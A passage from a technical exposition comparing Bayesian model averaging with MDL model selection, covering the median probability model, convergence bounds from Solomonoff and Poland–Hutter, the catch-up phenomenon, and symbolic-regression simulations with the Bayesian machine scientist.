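Two fixed hypotheses are enough to show how noise affects the error added by predicting from one model. Suppose the mean outcome is either 0 or δ, each with prior probability one half, and the forecaster has N observations with noise σ. If the less probable hypothesis has posterior probability r, the MDL prediction differs from the averaged prediction by rδ, which adds r²δ² to the expected squared error. Over many datasets, the mean increase is δ² times the expected value of r².

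The expected value of r² depends only on the ratio s = √N·δ/σ, the gap between the hypotheses divided by the standard error of the sample mean. The log posterior odds in favour of the true hypothesis, Λ, are normally distributed with mean s²/2 and variance s². Since r = 1/(1 + e^|Λ|), numerically integrating r² over this distribution gives its expected value.

| s = √N·δ/σ | Excess error of averaging, in units of σ²/N | Added cost of the MDL model, in units of σ²/N | Added cost, in units of δ² |
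|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.042 | 0.166 |
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.185 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.444 | 0.157 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.274 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.037 | 0.011 | 0.0003 |

As a fraction of σ², the extra squared error from using one model peaks at 0.187/N when s is about 2.2, where the standard error is a little under half the gap. It is small at low noise because the data clearly distinguish the models and r is almost zero. It is also small at high noise because the two predictions differ by very little compared with σ, even though r is close to one half. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues report the same pattern.

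With ten observations, predicting from one model instead of the average adds at most 1.9% of σ² to the mean squared error, which raises the root-mean-square error by less than 1%. With 100 observations, it adds at most 0.19% of σ².

The added error from predicting with one model instead of the average looks more serious when measured in other ways. In units of δ², it keeps growing with the noise and approaches one quarter, with no peak at intermediate noise. As a share of the MDL model's excess error, it is 29% at s = 2 and 41% at s = 0.5. The peak at intermediate noise therefore comes partly from dividing by σ², and anyone who wants to know the hidden mean, rather than the next noisy reading, gains most from averaging when the noise is high.

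The figure of 0.187/N applies only to two hypotheses without free parameters. In a search over many formulas, more than two can be plausible at once. With two hypotheses, predicting from the MDL model instead of the average adds at most a quarter of the squared gap to the squared error, but in the example with three models it added 0.36 of the squared gap.

### The median probability model

Sometimes a forecaster has to use a single model, either to understand a subject or to make predictions quickly, as Heckerman and Meek mention. By the squared-error identity, the best single model is the one whose predictions are closest to the average over the inputs the forecaster expects to meet. Barbieri and Berger looked for conditions under which the best single model is also the most probable one, but were surprised to find that every optimality theorem they could prove was about a model other than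 the most probable one.

In linear regression with k candidate variables, each model includes a subset of the variables. The inclusion probability p_i of a variable is the total posterior probability of all the models that contain it. The median probability model consists of the variables whose p_i is at least 1/2.

A short formula explains why this works. Assume that the variables are uncorrelated in future inputs, and that the estimate β_i of each coefficient is the same in every model that includes it. The cost of a model is then

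Σ β_i² q_i (l_i − p_i)²

Here q_i is the mean square of variable i in future inputs, and l_i is 1 if the model includes the variable and 0 if it doesn't. Each variable adds separately to the extra prediction error, by β_i² q_i (1 − p_i)² if it is included and β_i² q_i p_i² if it is left out, so including it is better exactly when p_i is above one half. The model made up of those variables must also be one of the candidates, which is certain if every combination of variables is allowed.

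Barbieri and Berger prove a second version for nested models, each of which adds terms to the one before. This version allows correlated variables, as long as future inputs resemble past ones and all the models use least-squares estimates or shrink them by the same factor. The median model is the first one at which the posterior probabilities, added up from the simplest model, reach one half.

Suppose a constant, a line and a parabola have posterior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The constant is the MDL model, but the linear term has an inclusion probability of 0.6, so the line is the median model. Let A and B be the average squared contributions of the linear and quadratic terms, written so that the terms are uncorrelated. Predicting from the constant instead of the average adds 0.36A + 0.09B to the expected squared error. The line adds 0.16A + 0.09B and the parabola adds 0.16A + 0.49B,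 so the line is the best single choice whatever A and B are.

Barbieri and Berger used Hald's data, a real textbook dataset with 13 observations and four candidate variables. They gave all 16 models equal priors and computed each one's distance from the model average.

| Variables in the model | Posterior probability | Cost of using it alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 (MDL model) | 0.275 | 8.19 |
| 1, 2, 4 (median model) | 0.191 | 0.18 |
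| 1, 2, 3 | 0.171 | 1.21 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0.160 | 1.71 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.050 | 0.47 |

Four models predict better than the MDL model even though they are less probable. One of them is the model with all four variables, which has a posterior probability of only 5%. The theorems don't cover this case, because the variables are correlated and the models aren't nested, but the median model still predicts best.

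The median model can also be less sensitive to the prior. Barbieri and Berger compared four nested models on the same data, first with equal priors and then with priors that decrease along the sequence. Changing the prior changed the MDL model to a simpler one that predicted worse, but the median model stayed the same.

They also ran a simulation in which the true curve, −ln(1 − x), was not among the candidates, which were polynomials of increasing degree. With 30 observations and a noise variance of 1, the average squared distance from the true curve was 0.99 for the most probable model, 0.89 for the median model and 0.84 for averaging. Across nine combinations of sample size and prior, the most probable model's error was between 0% and 18% higher than that of averaging. The median model's error was always close to that of averaging and slightly lower in a few settings, which is possible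 because averaging is optimal only in expectation over the posterior, and the posterior covers only the candidate models.

In 1983 Ritei Shibata used this curve to show that BIC predicts worse than AIC, a criterion with a lighter penalty on parameters. Many readers concluded that Bayesian methods fail when the true model is not among the candidates. Barbieri and Berger reply that BIC at best identifies the most probable model, which is often not the Bayesian choice for prediction. Dutta, Bogdan and Ghosh (2015), in *Model Selection and Multiple Testing*, also treat finding the true model and predicting well as separate goals, and warn that one selection rule may not achieve both.

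The median rule can fail when variables are nearly identical. Suppose each candidate model contains at most one variable, and three or more variables are almost identical and all predict the outcome well. The posterior probability is then split among them, no variable reaches one half, and the median model leaves them all out and predicts a constant. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (Barbieri, Berger and colleagues, 2018) found that such correlations can make the median model slightly worse than the best single model, but that they harm the most probable model more. For exact copies of a variable, the one-half threshold should apply to the probability that at least one copy belongs in the model.

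Many expressions in symbolic regression are near-duplicates that trace almost the same curve. The formulas aren't lists of variables, so "the median formula" has no obvious definition, but the underlying rule still applies. Once a program has computed the average, it can search its list for the formula closest to that average, and that formula has the lowest expected squared error of any on the list.

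### Plug-in parameters

The examples so far gave each model one definite prediction, as the plug-in method does. In the full average, the forecaster first averages each model's forecast over the posterior of that model's parameters, then averages over models. Both formulas for the extra loss still hold if k runs over every combination of a model and its parameter values. *Better together?* (2017) states that, for parameters within one model, the best forecast under log loss averages the likelihood over the distribution of the parameters.

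Plugging in posterior means adds nothing to the expected squared error if the prediction is linear in the parameters, which is why the plug-in predictions for the thermometer had the right central values. If the prediction is nonlinear, plugging in can add error even when the formula is certainly correct. Suppose y = e^(θx), and the posterior for θ is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3. At x = 2 the plug-in prediction is e² = 7.4, while the average over θ is e^2.18 = 8.8, so plugging in adds 2.1 to the expected squared error. When the formula is uncertain too, the gap due to the parameters and the gap due to the model add up before squaring, so they can reinforce or partly cancel each other.

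Under log loss, even linear formulas lose something, because a plug-in forecast is too narrow. If σ is known and the parameter prior is flat, uncertainty about the parameters raises the variance of the forecast from σ² to σ²(1 + h). For the constant, h is 1/N. For the line it is 1/N + (x − x̄)²/Σ(x_i − x̄)², where x̄ is the average input. The cost of leaving this out is

½ [h − ln(1 + h)]

Predicting from one fitted model instead of the average adds 0.003 nats of expected log loss for the constant with nine readings. For the line at hour 12, h (the variance of the fitted value divided by σ²) is 0.93 and the added loss is 0.14 nats, because errors in the slope have a larger effect farther outside the range of the data. If σ is also unknown, the averaged forecast is a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

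Averaging over a flat prior widens the forecast but doesn't remove the error in the estimates. If the room's temperature really drifts by b degrees an hour, the fitted line's excess squared error at hour 12 averages 0.59 over repeated sets of nine readings. The constant's averages 49b² + 0.07, so when the drift is below about 0.10 degrees an hour, the constant predicts better than the line, even though the line is the true formula. Clarke and Yao make the same point about complex systems, where a simplified model may have slightly more bias but much less variance than the true model with estimated parameters.

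### The sense in which averaging is optimal

Both formulas take expectations under the posterior. Averaged over possible datasets, these expectations weight each possible truth by its prior probability. Model averaging therefore predicts best on average over the prior, but it can do worse than a single model for a particular truth.

Suppose there are no data yet and two hypotheses, one predicting 0 with a prior probability of 90% and the other predicting 1 with a prior probability of 10%. MDL predicts 0, and averaging predicts 0.1. If the first hypothesis is true, the excess error is 0 for MDL and 0.01 for averaging. If the second is true, it is 1 for MDL and 0.81 for averaging. Weighted by the prior, the expected excess error is 0.10 for MDL and 0.09 for averaging, because averaging's much smaller error under the second hypothesis outweighs its slightly larger error under the first.

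Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, warns that averaging is not guaranteed to do well in every situation, and mentions anecdotal evidence that it can have a larger squared error than ordinary least squares when there are few candidate variables. Barbieri and Berger add that "optimal" means optimal only under the posterior in use. If the weights come from BIC and the parameter estimates from a separate flat prior, the calculation does not correspond to any single prior, and the method may even be open to a Dutch book.

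The result also requires the right prior and likelihood. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) emphasises that the weights are sensitive to the width of the parameter priors. Making the prior for one parameter ten times wider hardly changes the fitted curve, but it divides the model's marginal likelihood by about ten, and Steel notes that this sensitivity doesn't disappear in large samples. An error in the likelihood can also distort the weights. Assuming half the true σ multiplies the log-likelihood ratio between two fixed hypotheses by four. With equal priors, a posterior probability of 73% becomes 98%, which makes averaging nearly the same as selection. If no candidate is true, the posterior doesn't describe how outcomes occur, and the guarantee no longer holds.

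A wrong prior affects selection as well, because the choice of MDL model depends on the same weights. For two models, we can calculate how wrong the weights must be before selection predicts better than averaging. Suppose the forecaster gives the preferred model a weight of w, its correct posterior probability is v, and the two models' predictions differ by d. Compared with the correctly weighted average, averaging with the wrong weights adds (w − v)²d² to the expected squared error, and selection adds (1 − v)²d². Selection is better only if v exceeds (1 + w)/2, which means the forecaster gave the preferred model far too little weight.

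For the thermometer, BIC gives the line a weight of 0.71. Selecting the line predicts better than averaging with that weight only if the correct weight is above 0.85. If all slopes between −1 and +1 were equally likely beforehand, the correct weight is 0.44. Compared with using the correct weight, averaging with the BIC weights then adds 0.14 to the expected squared error at hour 12, and selecting the line adds 0.62.

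## Convergence theorems for the two kinds of predictor

The loss in accuracy from using one model for a single prediction depends on the posterior at that moment, so we can't infer from it how errors add up as data accumulate. Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the total error of averaging is finite and small. Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter later proved that the total error of MDL is also finite but can be exponentially larger.

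Both results concern a forecaster who sees outcomes one at a time and gives probabilities for each before it arrives. The forecaster has a finite or countably infinite list of models, each with a prior probability. Each model is fully specified, such as a coin that lands heads with probability exactly 0.6 or a line with a slope of exactly 0.2. One of the models is true, and its prior probability is w. The bounds hold whichever model is true, not only on average over the prior.

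### Solomonoff's bound for averaging

At each step, take the difference between the true probability and the forecast probability of each possible outcome, square the differences and add them up. Solomonoff's theorem limits the sum of these errors over an infinite sequence:

expected total squared error of averaging ≤ ln(1/w)

Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, call the proof surprisingly simple. Let p(x₁…xₙ) be the true probability of a sequence, and let p̄(x₁…xₙ) be its average probability under all the models, weighted by their priors. The true model contributes w · p to this average, so p̄ is at least w · p, and

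ln [p(x₁…xₙ) / p̄(x₁…xₙ)] ≤ ln(1/w)

The left side is a sum with one term per step, ln [p(xₜ|past) / p̄(xₜ|past)]. The expected value of each term is the relative entropy between the true forecast and the averaged one. The relative entropies therefore add up to at most ln(1/w) in expectation, however long the sequence is. The squared error at each step is never larger than the relative entropy, so the expected sum of squared errors is also at most ln(1/w).

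If w is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the limit is 20 ln 2 ≈ 13.9. With two possible outcomes, a forecast that is off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.02, so the expected number of forecasts off by more than 0.1 is at most 693 in the infinite sequence. A finite total also means the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one, since errors above any given size must eventually stop.

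### Three ways to predict with MDL

Poland and Hutter distinguish static, dynamic and hybrid MDL. Static MDL, the method discussed so far, predicts from the current MDL model alone. Dynamic MDL adds each possible next outcome to the data in turn, finds the best model for each extended sequence, and compares the resulting description lengths. Hybrid MDL runs the same search but leaves the priors out of the final comparison.

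Suppose a coin is either fair or always lands tails, with equal priors, and the first toss is tails. Averaging gives heads a probability of 1/6 on the next toss. Static MDL selects the coin that always lands tails, so it gives heads a probability of zero. For dynamic MDL, the best description of "tails, tails" has a joint probability of 1/2 and the best description of "tails, heads" has 1/8. Rescaling these to sum to one gives heads a probability of 1/5.

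If the coin is fair, static MDL has an infinite expected log loss, because heads may follow a first toss of tails. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, use a similar example to explain why they measure squared error instead. By the proof above, the expected log loss of averaging exceeds that of the true model by at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats over the whole sequence.

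Only hybrid MDL can fail to converge. In one of Poland and Hutter's examples, a fair-coin model has a prior probability of 2/3, and a second model, with a prior of 1/3, makes heads certain on the first toss and is fair afterwards. If the first toss is heads, the two models have equal posterior probabilities from then on. If the forecaster alternates between them to break the tie, the value hybrid MDL assigns to the next outcome alternates between 1/4 and 1, while static and dynamic MDL correctly assign it 1/2.

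A fixed rule for ties solves the problem in this example but not in general. Poland and Hutter construct another rival to the fair coin. Its forecasts depend on past tosses in a way that, with probability at least 3/4, makes the more probable model keep changing forever. At each change the hybrid value jumps to about 3/8 or 2/3. The selected model eventually stops changing if every model treats the outcomes as independent and no possible outcome has a probability below some fixed minimum.

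### Poland and Hutter's bounds for MDL

Static and dynamic MDL both converge to the true probabilities with probability one, and the total squared error has a finite limit.

| Method | Limit on expected total squared error | Limit if w = 2⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | ln(1/w) | 13.9 |
| Dynamic MDL, rescaled | 1/w + ln(1/w) | 1.05 million |
| Dynamic MDL, not rescaled | 8/w | 8.4 million |
| Static MDL | 21/w | 22 million |

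The term 1/w comes from the rescaling. Let m(x₁…xₙ) be the highest joint probability of any single model and the data. Like the average, m is at least w · p, so this part of the proof again gives ln(1/w). But the values of m for all the next outcomes can add up to more than m for the data so far, since a different model may be best for each outcome. Rescaling divides by their sum, which then lowers the forecast probability of the true outcome. At each step, the expected log loss from rescaling is at most 1/w times the growth in the total of m over all sequences. That total cannot exceed one, because m is at most the average p̄, so the expected losses from rescaling add up to at most 1/w. Poland and Hutter then bound the distance between dynamic and static forecasts in a similar way, which gives the larger constant for static MDL.

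Forecasts can converge even if MDL never selects the true model. Suppose the true model produces only zeros and has a prior of 1/8. Its rival has a prior of 7/8 and assigns probability 2⁻ᵗ to a one at step t. The rival assigns an endless run of zeros probability 0.29, and multiplying this by its prior gives about 0.25, which is more than the true model's 1/8. MDL therefore always selects the wrong model, although its forecasts quickly become almost perfect.

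The theorem also covers any loss that stays between 0 and 1. The average extra loss per prediction, compared with knowing the true probabilities, tends to zero. Poland and Hutter doubt that their bounds matter much in practice, because 1/w can be huge.

### A set of models that makes MDL slow

A simple example proves that the limit for MDL can't be improved by more than a constant factor. A machine prints ones forever. The list contains this true model and N − 1 rivals that print ones until they switch permanently to zeros, each at a different step from 1 to N − 1. Each of the N models has a prior of 1/N.

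After any run of ones shorter than N − 1, one remaining model predicts a zero next and all the others predict a one. Dynamic MDL uses only the best model for each outcome. These two models have equal joint probabilities, so it gives zero and one a probability of 1/2 each. The squared error is 1/2 at every step, and the total is (N − 1)/2, or about 524,000 when N = 2²⁰.

Averaging gives each outcome a probability equal to the fraction of remaining models that predict it. If k models remain, a zero gets probability 1/k, and the squared error is 2/k². These errors add up to only 1.29 over all the steps.

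In this example, static MDL's error depends on tiny differences in the prior. If the true model has slightly more weight than its rivals, static MDL selects it at once and makes no errors. If each rival has slightly more weight than those that switch later, and the true model has the least, then at each of the first N − 1 steps static MDL selects the rival that is about to switch. It predicts a zero with certainty each time and is wrong, so its total squared error is about 2.1 million.

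Dynamic MDL still has a much larger error than averaging when the true model is drawn from the prior. If each of the N models is equally likely to be true, dynamic MDL's expected total error is about N/4, or 262,000, while the total for averaging is less than 2.

The problem arises when very many models match the truth on all the data so far but differ sharply from it on the next outcome. This could happen with formulas if readings arrive in time order and each candidate has a sudden step at a different future time. It is much less likely with smooth curves tested on inputs from a fixed range.

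### Small errors that add up

Such sudden changes can't happen with coin tosses, because each model gives heads a fixed probability. But Poland and Hutter (2004), in *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, found that MDL's total error can still grow in proportion to 1/w.

In their example, 2ᴺ coins have equal priors. The true coin is fair, and the others land heads with probability 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the one before. The squared error in static MDL's predicted probability of heads then adds up to at least (2ᴺ − 5)/84, which is about 12,500 for N = 20.

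Rival number k differs from the fair coin by 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, so selecting it gives a squared error of 4⁻ᵏ⁻¹ on each toss. The standard error of the observed frequency shrinks to that difference after about 4ᵏ tosses. Each rival therefore remains a plausible choice for a number of tosses inversely proportional to its squared error, and each one from the fifth onwards adds at least 1/84 to the total squared error.

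Averaging does far better here because nearly all of the million coins are almost exactly fair. Their combined weight keeps the averaged forecast close to 1/2, whereas MDL compares the coins one at a time and may select a rival that happens to fit slightly better. The result barely depends on the prior of the true coin, and still holds if the fair coin has twice the weight of each rival.

A total of 12,500 sounds alarming, but most of it comes extremely late. The tenth rival becomes distinguishable from a fair coin after about a million tosses, and the twentieth after about a trillion. The last of the million rivals would take around 4 to the power of a million. Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, the longer version of the coin paper, also limit the expected squared error after n tosses:

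(ln 2)K/2n + √(2(ln 2)K ln n)/n + 6 ln n/n

K is log₂(1/w), the length of the true model's description in bits. With K = 20 and a million tosses, the limit is 0.00011, corresponding to an error of about one percentage point in the probability of heads. So this forecaster predicts well at any realistic sample size, even though the total is very large.

For the machine that prints ones, however, dynamic MDL has the same large error at each of the first N − 1 steps. Poland and Hutter call this case critical and the slow decline in the coin example tolerable, and they suggest that total error may be the wrong measure of speed. They report that J. Q. Li and Tong Zhang proved fast-falling bounds on the error at each sample size for independent, identically distributed outcomes, if the prior gives little enough weight to its long tail of models. Penalizing complexity slightly more than usual has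 the same effect.

We therefore can't use the theorem for a million-to-one prior to determine how MDL performs with 100 noisy measurements. The total error may consist of large errors early on or of tiny errors spread over a very large number of observations, and only large early errors would contradict the claim that MDL predicts near-optimally.

### When MDL is nearly as fast

The coin example depends on having many rivals that are close to the truth and have descriptions as short as the truth's. Poland and Hutter prove that if the closest rivals have longer descriptions, MDL's total error grows only in proportion to log₂(1/w), as it does for averaging.

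One such list contains every probability that can be written with a finite number of binary digits, such as 0.101, which is 5/8. The prior must give each probability a description at least as long as its number of digits. With Poland and Hutter's code, a probability with 14 binary digits has a 20-bit description, so w is again 2⁻²⁰. In their numerical simulations, the total squared error was at most half the description length, or 10 here, compared with at least 12,500 for the badly arranged list. The bound they can prove has a much larger constant, though they suspect that the best constant is about 16.

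The result still holds if a smooth function such as a polynomial distorts the spacing of the probabilities, so it applies to some problems of estimating a physical parameter. The total also stays small when the list is short, because with N coins it is at most proportional to N + log₂(1/w), however their probabilities are spaced. Poland and Hutter leave open what happens if the prior comes from the length of the shortest computer program for each probability, but they show that an odd choice of programming language can recreate the bad example.

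In symbolic regression, many formulas may be nearly identical to the true one, but selecting one of them causes very little error. The theorems for well-spaced lists apply only to coin flips, and nobody has shown that the usual priors over formulas meet a similar condition.

For models with continuous parameters, the total error is infinite for both MDL and model averaging. The error at step n falls roughly as 1/n, so the total grows as ln n. The two methods behave alike in this respect under suitable conditions and with a suitable prior.

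### Classification and regression

*Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) extends the theorems to problems in which each outcome depends on an input. The inputs can come from any source, including one that reacts to earlier outcomes. For classification, where the outcome is one of a finite number of labels, the limit for static MDL is again 21/w.

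Regression needs a different measure of error, because the squared difference between two probability densities can be arbitrarily large even if the distributions are similar. Poland and Hutter use the squared Hellinger distance, which is the integral of the squared difference between the square roots of the densities. Its expected total is at most ln(1/w) for averaging and 21/w for static MDL.

If every model has normal noise with the same known σ, static MDL selects the curve f that minimizes

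Σ (yₜ − f(xₜ))² + 2σ² ln(1/w_f)

where w_f is the prior probability of that curve. If the selected curve differs from the true one by d at some input, the squared Hellinger distance there is 2[1 − exp(−d²/8σ²)], or about d²/4σ² when d is small. The theorem therefore limits the error relative to the noise, and doubling σ quadruples the total squared error that it allows. With probability one, the selected curve's predictions converge to those of the true curve.

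The bound for static MDL is very loose. A prediction error of 0.1σ corresponds to a squared Hellinger distance of 0.0025. With w = 2⁻²⁰, the static MDL bound allows nearly nine billion errors of that size, while the bound for averaging allows about 5,500.

All these guarantees require the truth to be on the list; without it, both MDL and averaging can fail badly.

### When averaging changes models too late

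Solomonoff's bound compares averaging with the true model. If the forecaster must also learn each model's parameters, averaging can have a weakness that *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) calls the catch-up phenomenon. A simple model often predicts better at first because it has fewer parameters to learn, while a more complex one predicts better later. Posterior weights depend on how well each model has predicted since the start, so the simple model keeps its weight long after the complex one has begun to predict better.

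In their example, two Markov chains predict the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. The first-order chain bases its forecast on the previous character, and the second-order chain uses the previous two. Both average over their unknown probabilities with a uniform prior. The first-order chain predicts better for about the first 100,000 characters and builds up a lead of about 40,000 bits in total log loss. The second-order chain predicts better from then on, but its total catches up only after about 310,000 characters.

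With equal priors, the second-order chain has a posterior probability of about 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ at the 100,000th character. Averaging therefore relies almost entirely on the first-order chain for the next 210,000 characters, and uses 40,000 more bits than the second-order chain would, or about 0.19 bits per character. MDL does no better, because it selects the first-order chain for the same 210,000 characters.

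The guarantee for averaging still holds. With two models and equal priors, its total log loss is at most one bit above that of the better model, whatever the data. The forecaster could do much better by using the first-order chain for the first 100,000 characters and the second-order chain afterwards, but neither model makes this switch.

The delay also shows that the uniform prior is a poor one for English text, which is nothing like a typical draw from it. If the text came from a second-order chain with probabilities drawn from that prior, the chance that the first-order chain would ever lead by 40,000 bits would be at most 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰. Changing the prior may not remove the delay, however, since van Erven and colleagues report the same phenomenon with other common priors, including the Jeffreys prior.

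Their remedy is to average over sequences of models. Each sequence specifies which model to use first, when to switch and which model to use next, with any number of switches. The forecaster gives every sequence a prior probability and takes the Bayesian average of their forecasts. This average, which they call the switch distribution, follows the first-order chain at the start of the novel and changes to the second-order chain almost as soon as the latter predicts better.

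The argument behind Solomonoff's bound shows that the average over sequences can't do worse than any one sequence by more than the logarithm of that sequence's inverse prior probability. If the prior spreads a single switch evenly over the first million characters, specifying the right moment takes about 20 bits, and the switch saves 40,000. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of observations times the number of models.

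Van Erven and colleagues use the phenomenon to explain why BIC can predict worse than AIC when no model is true but ever larger models approach the truth. In such cases AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation often converge at the best possible rate, while BIC and other Bayesian methods can be slower by a factor of up to ln n. But AIC and cross-validation may not select a true model even with unlimited data. The switch distribution selects a true model under conditions only slightly stricter than those for Bayesian selection. It also reaches the best worst-case rate in several problems where no model is true, including estimating densities with histograms, and its rate is never much worse than that of ordinary averaging.

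## Prediction error in simulations with a known formula

In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true formula and can measure how well the MDL model predicts from 100 noisy measurements, which the convergence theorems can't establish. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues ran such a simulation.

### The formulas and the search program

They drew two formulas from their prior, each with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The first is

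y = c₁ · x₁ · (c₂ + x₂) · cos(x₁)

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. To make a dataset, they chose both inputs uniformly at random between −2 and 2, calculated y and added normally distributed noise. The datasets had 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 points. The noise σ ranged from roughly 0.1 to 10 for the first formula and from 0.01 to 100 for the second.

A search program received only the inputs and the noisy outcomes, so it also had to estimate σ. The researchers took the formula with the shortest description among those the program visited, used it to predict a second dataset generated in the same way, and calculated the root-mean-square error.

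Both the prior and the program come from *A Bayesian machine scientist* (Guimerà, Reichardt and colleagues, 2020). The prior reflects how often each operation appears in 4,080 formulas from Wikipedia. Apart from a constant that is the same for every formula, the cost of naming a formula is

−ln p(m) = Σ (α n + β n²)

The sum runs over the possible operations, n is the number of times an operation appears in the formula, and each operation has its own α and β. The first test formula contains three multiplications, one addition and one cosine, so the multiplications contribute 3α + 9β. Because of the squared term, each further use of the same operation adds more to the sum than the previous one. A formula with no operations, such as a bare constant, adds nothing to the sum and is therefore the most probable before any data are seen.

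Leaving out the prior would mean treating all formulas as equally plausible. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo point out that this favours complicated formulas as a group, because they exponentially outnumber simple ones.

The program, also called the Bayesian machine scientist, stores each formula as a tree, with operations at the branching nodes and variables and constants at the end nodes. A tree can have at most 50 nodes. At each step the program proposes a small change to the formula. Starting from θ·x₁, for example, it might change the operation to get θ + x₁, add a term to get θ·x₁ + x₂, or replace the block x₁ to get θ·exp(x₂).

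It then applies the Metropolis rule, a standard method for sampling from a probability distribution. In the rule's simplest form, the program always accepts a formula with a shorter description, and accepts one whose description is d nats longer with probability e^(−d), which is 14% for two nats. Over a long run, the program visits each formula in proportion to the formula's posterior probability. To avoid getting stuck near one mediocre formula, it runs several copies of the search at different "temperatures". Hotter copies accept longer descriptions more readily, and copies at neighbouring temperatures sometimes exchange formulas.

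### Errors at low, intermediate and high noise

Prediction error is naturally reported as the root-mean-square error divided by σ, a ratio that can't be below 1 on average. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found that the MDL model's ratio was close to 1 at low and high noise but rose above 1 in between, especially in small samples. Their plot scales run up to 2.2 for the first formula and 2.75 for the second, so the worst ratios were probably a little over 2 and about 2.5.

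A ratio of 2 means a mean squared error of 4σ², of which 3σ² is excess error. A ratio of 1.01 means an excess error of 0.02σ². Even someone who knew the true formula would not reach a ratio of exactly 1, because they would still have to estimate the constants. Estimating two constants adds about 2σ²/N to the mean squared error, which gives a ratio of about 1.04 with 25 points and 1.0025 with 400.

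As in the earlier example with two fixed hypotheses, the results are near-optimal for different reasons at low and high noise. At low noise, the MDL model is the true formula, so it is accurate even between the data points. At high noise, even a wrong formula can have an error that is small compared with σ. If the true surface varies by a tenth of σ around its mean, a forecaster who ignores the inputs and always predicts that mean has a ratio of 1.005. A ratio near 1 at high noise is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster has learned anything.

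The ratios are largest at intermediate noise levels, where the true formula stops being the MDL model. The researchers say that prediction is hard for all approaches at these levels.

### The neural network as a benchmark

For comparison, the researchers trained a neural network on the same datasets. It had two inputs, four hidden layers of ten units each and one output, with 371 adjustable parameters in total. They stopped training once the error on a separate validation set had been rising for 100 passes through the data, repeated the procedure three times and kept the best network. The validation set gave the network some extra data.

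At high noise the network predicted as well as the MDL model. As the noise decreased, its error fell at first and then levelled off, because the network interpolates imperfectly between data points and measuring the same points more precisely does little to correct this. If the interpolation error is 0.5, for example, the network's error ratio is √(1 + 0.25/σ²), which is 1.005 at σ = 5, 1.4 at σ = 0.5 and 5.1 at σ = 0.1. According to a preprint of the study, random forests, which average many decision trees, did significantly worse than the network.

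The advantage of the formula search depends on the data coming from a short formula. *A systematic study of the performance of Feedforward Neural Networks* (De los Ríos Romero, 2021), an earlier master's thesis by a co-author of the study, compared the methods on data from another neural network and on noisy data from three formulas supplied by the machine scientist. No method beat the neural networks on noiseless data, but the machine scientist could outperform them on the noisy data when the noise was low.

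The network is the wrong comparison for a claim about selection and averaging, because both of those methods use the same formulas and prior, and the network uses neither. The researchers could have compared the MDL model with model averaging using little extra computation. Their program visits formulas in proportion to their posterior probability, so averaging the predictions of the visited formulas approximates full model averaging. The main article reports only the errors of the MDL model and the network.

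The results put an upper bound on how much averaging could reduce the error at low and high noise. If the MDL model's ratio is 1.01, no other method can reduce the root-mean-square error by more than 1%. At a ratio of 2, a better method might halve the error or might not reduce it at all, and the experiment can't show which.

*Uncovering the limits of model discovery*, a plain-language account of the study, says that the best summary of the data "also makes the best predictions about unseen data", but the research article says that averaging predicts best. The account also says that machine scientists extrapolate more accurately than neural networks at low noise. But the main experiment tested only interpolation, because the new inputs came from the same range as the old ones. Extrapolation would probably have favoured the search program even more at low noise, where it had found the true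 formula. At intermediate noise, a wrong formula that fits well between −2 and 2 could predict badly outside that range.

### Would averaging have removed the peak?

A simplified case suggests that averaging could lower the peak at intermediate noise without removing it. Suppose the only candidates are the true formula and the constant zero. Neither has free parameters, and σ is known. The true formula takes 20 more nats to encode, so the constant is 485 million times as probable before the data arrive. Let δ² be the mean squared value of the true formula over the inputs.

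As in the earlier example with two fixed hypotheses, the data shift the log odds towards the truth by Nδ²/2σ² on average, with a standard deviation of √N·δ/σ. The average shift cancels the 20 nats when Nδ²/σ² = 40. At that noise level, MDL selects the true formula in half of the datasets, which gives no excess error, and the constant in the other half, which gives an excess error of δ². The error of averaging follows from integrating the squared posterior probability of the constant over the distribution of the log odds.

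| Number of points | Error ratio of the constant | Error ratio of the MDL model | Error ratio of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.612 | 1.342 | 1.305 |
| 100 | 1.183 | 1.095 | 1.084 |
| 400 | 1.049 | 1.025 | 1.022 |

All the ratios fall as N grows, because the same 20 nats are spread over more data points. With 25 points, the constant can keep its lead until the true formula would explain quite a large part of the variation, but with 400 points it loses it while the omitted part is still small compared with the noise.

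Averaging reduces the MDL model's excess error by only 12%. The log odds have a standard deviation of 6.3 nats, so in 64% of the datasets one of the two candidates has a posterior probability above 95%. In those datasets, averaging predicts almost the same as the MDL model, and both methods are wrong if the favoured candidate is the constant.

This doesn't contradict the optimality of averaging, which holds on average over truths drawn from the prior. In this example, the prior hardly ever produces the true formula. The experiment can't test optimality because it uses only two fixed formulas. A proper test would draw hundreds of formulas from the prior, both simple and complicated, and average the errors over all of them. It would also have to draw the constants c₁ and c₂ from the forecaster's prior, which the BIC approximation leaves unspecified.

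Averaging may help more when there are more than two candidates. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo report that near the noise level at which the true formula can no longer be recovered, quite different formulas have similar description lengths. At lower noise, the formulas that come close to the best one all resemble the true formula, so averaging them improves predictions little over using the best one alone.

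### Other limits of the experiment

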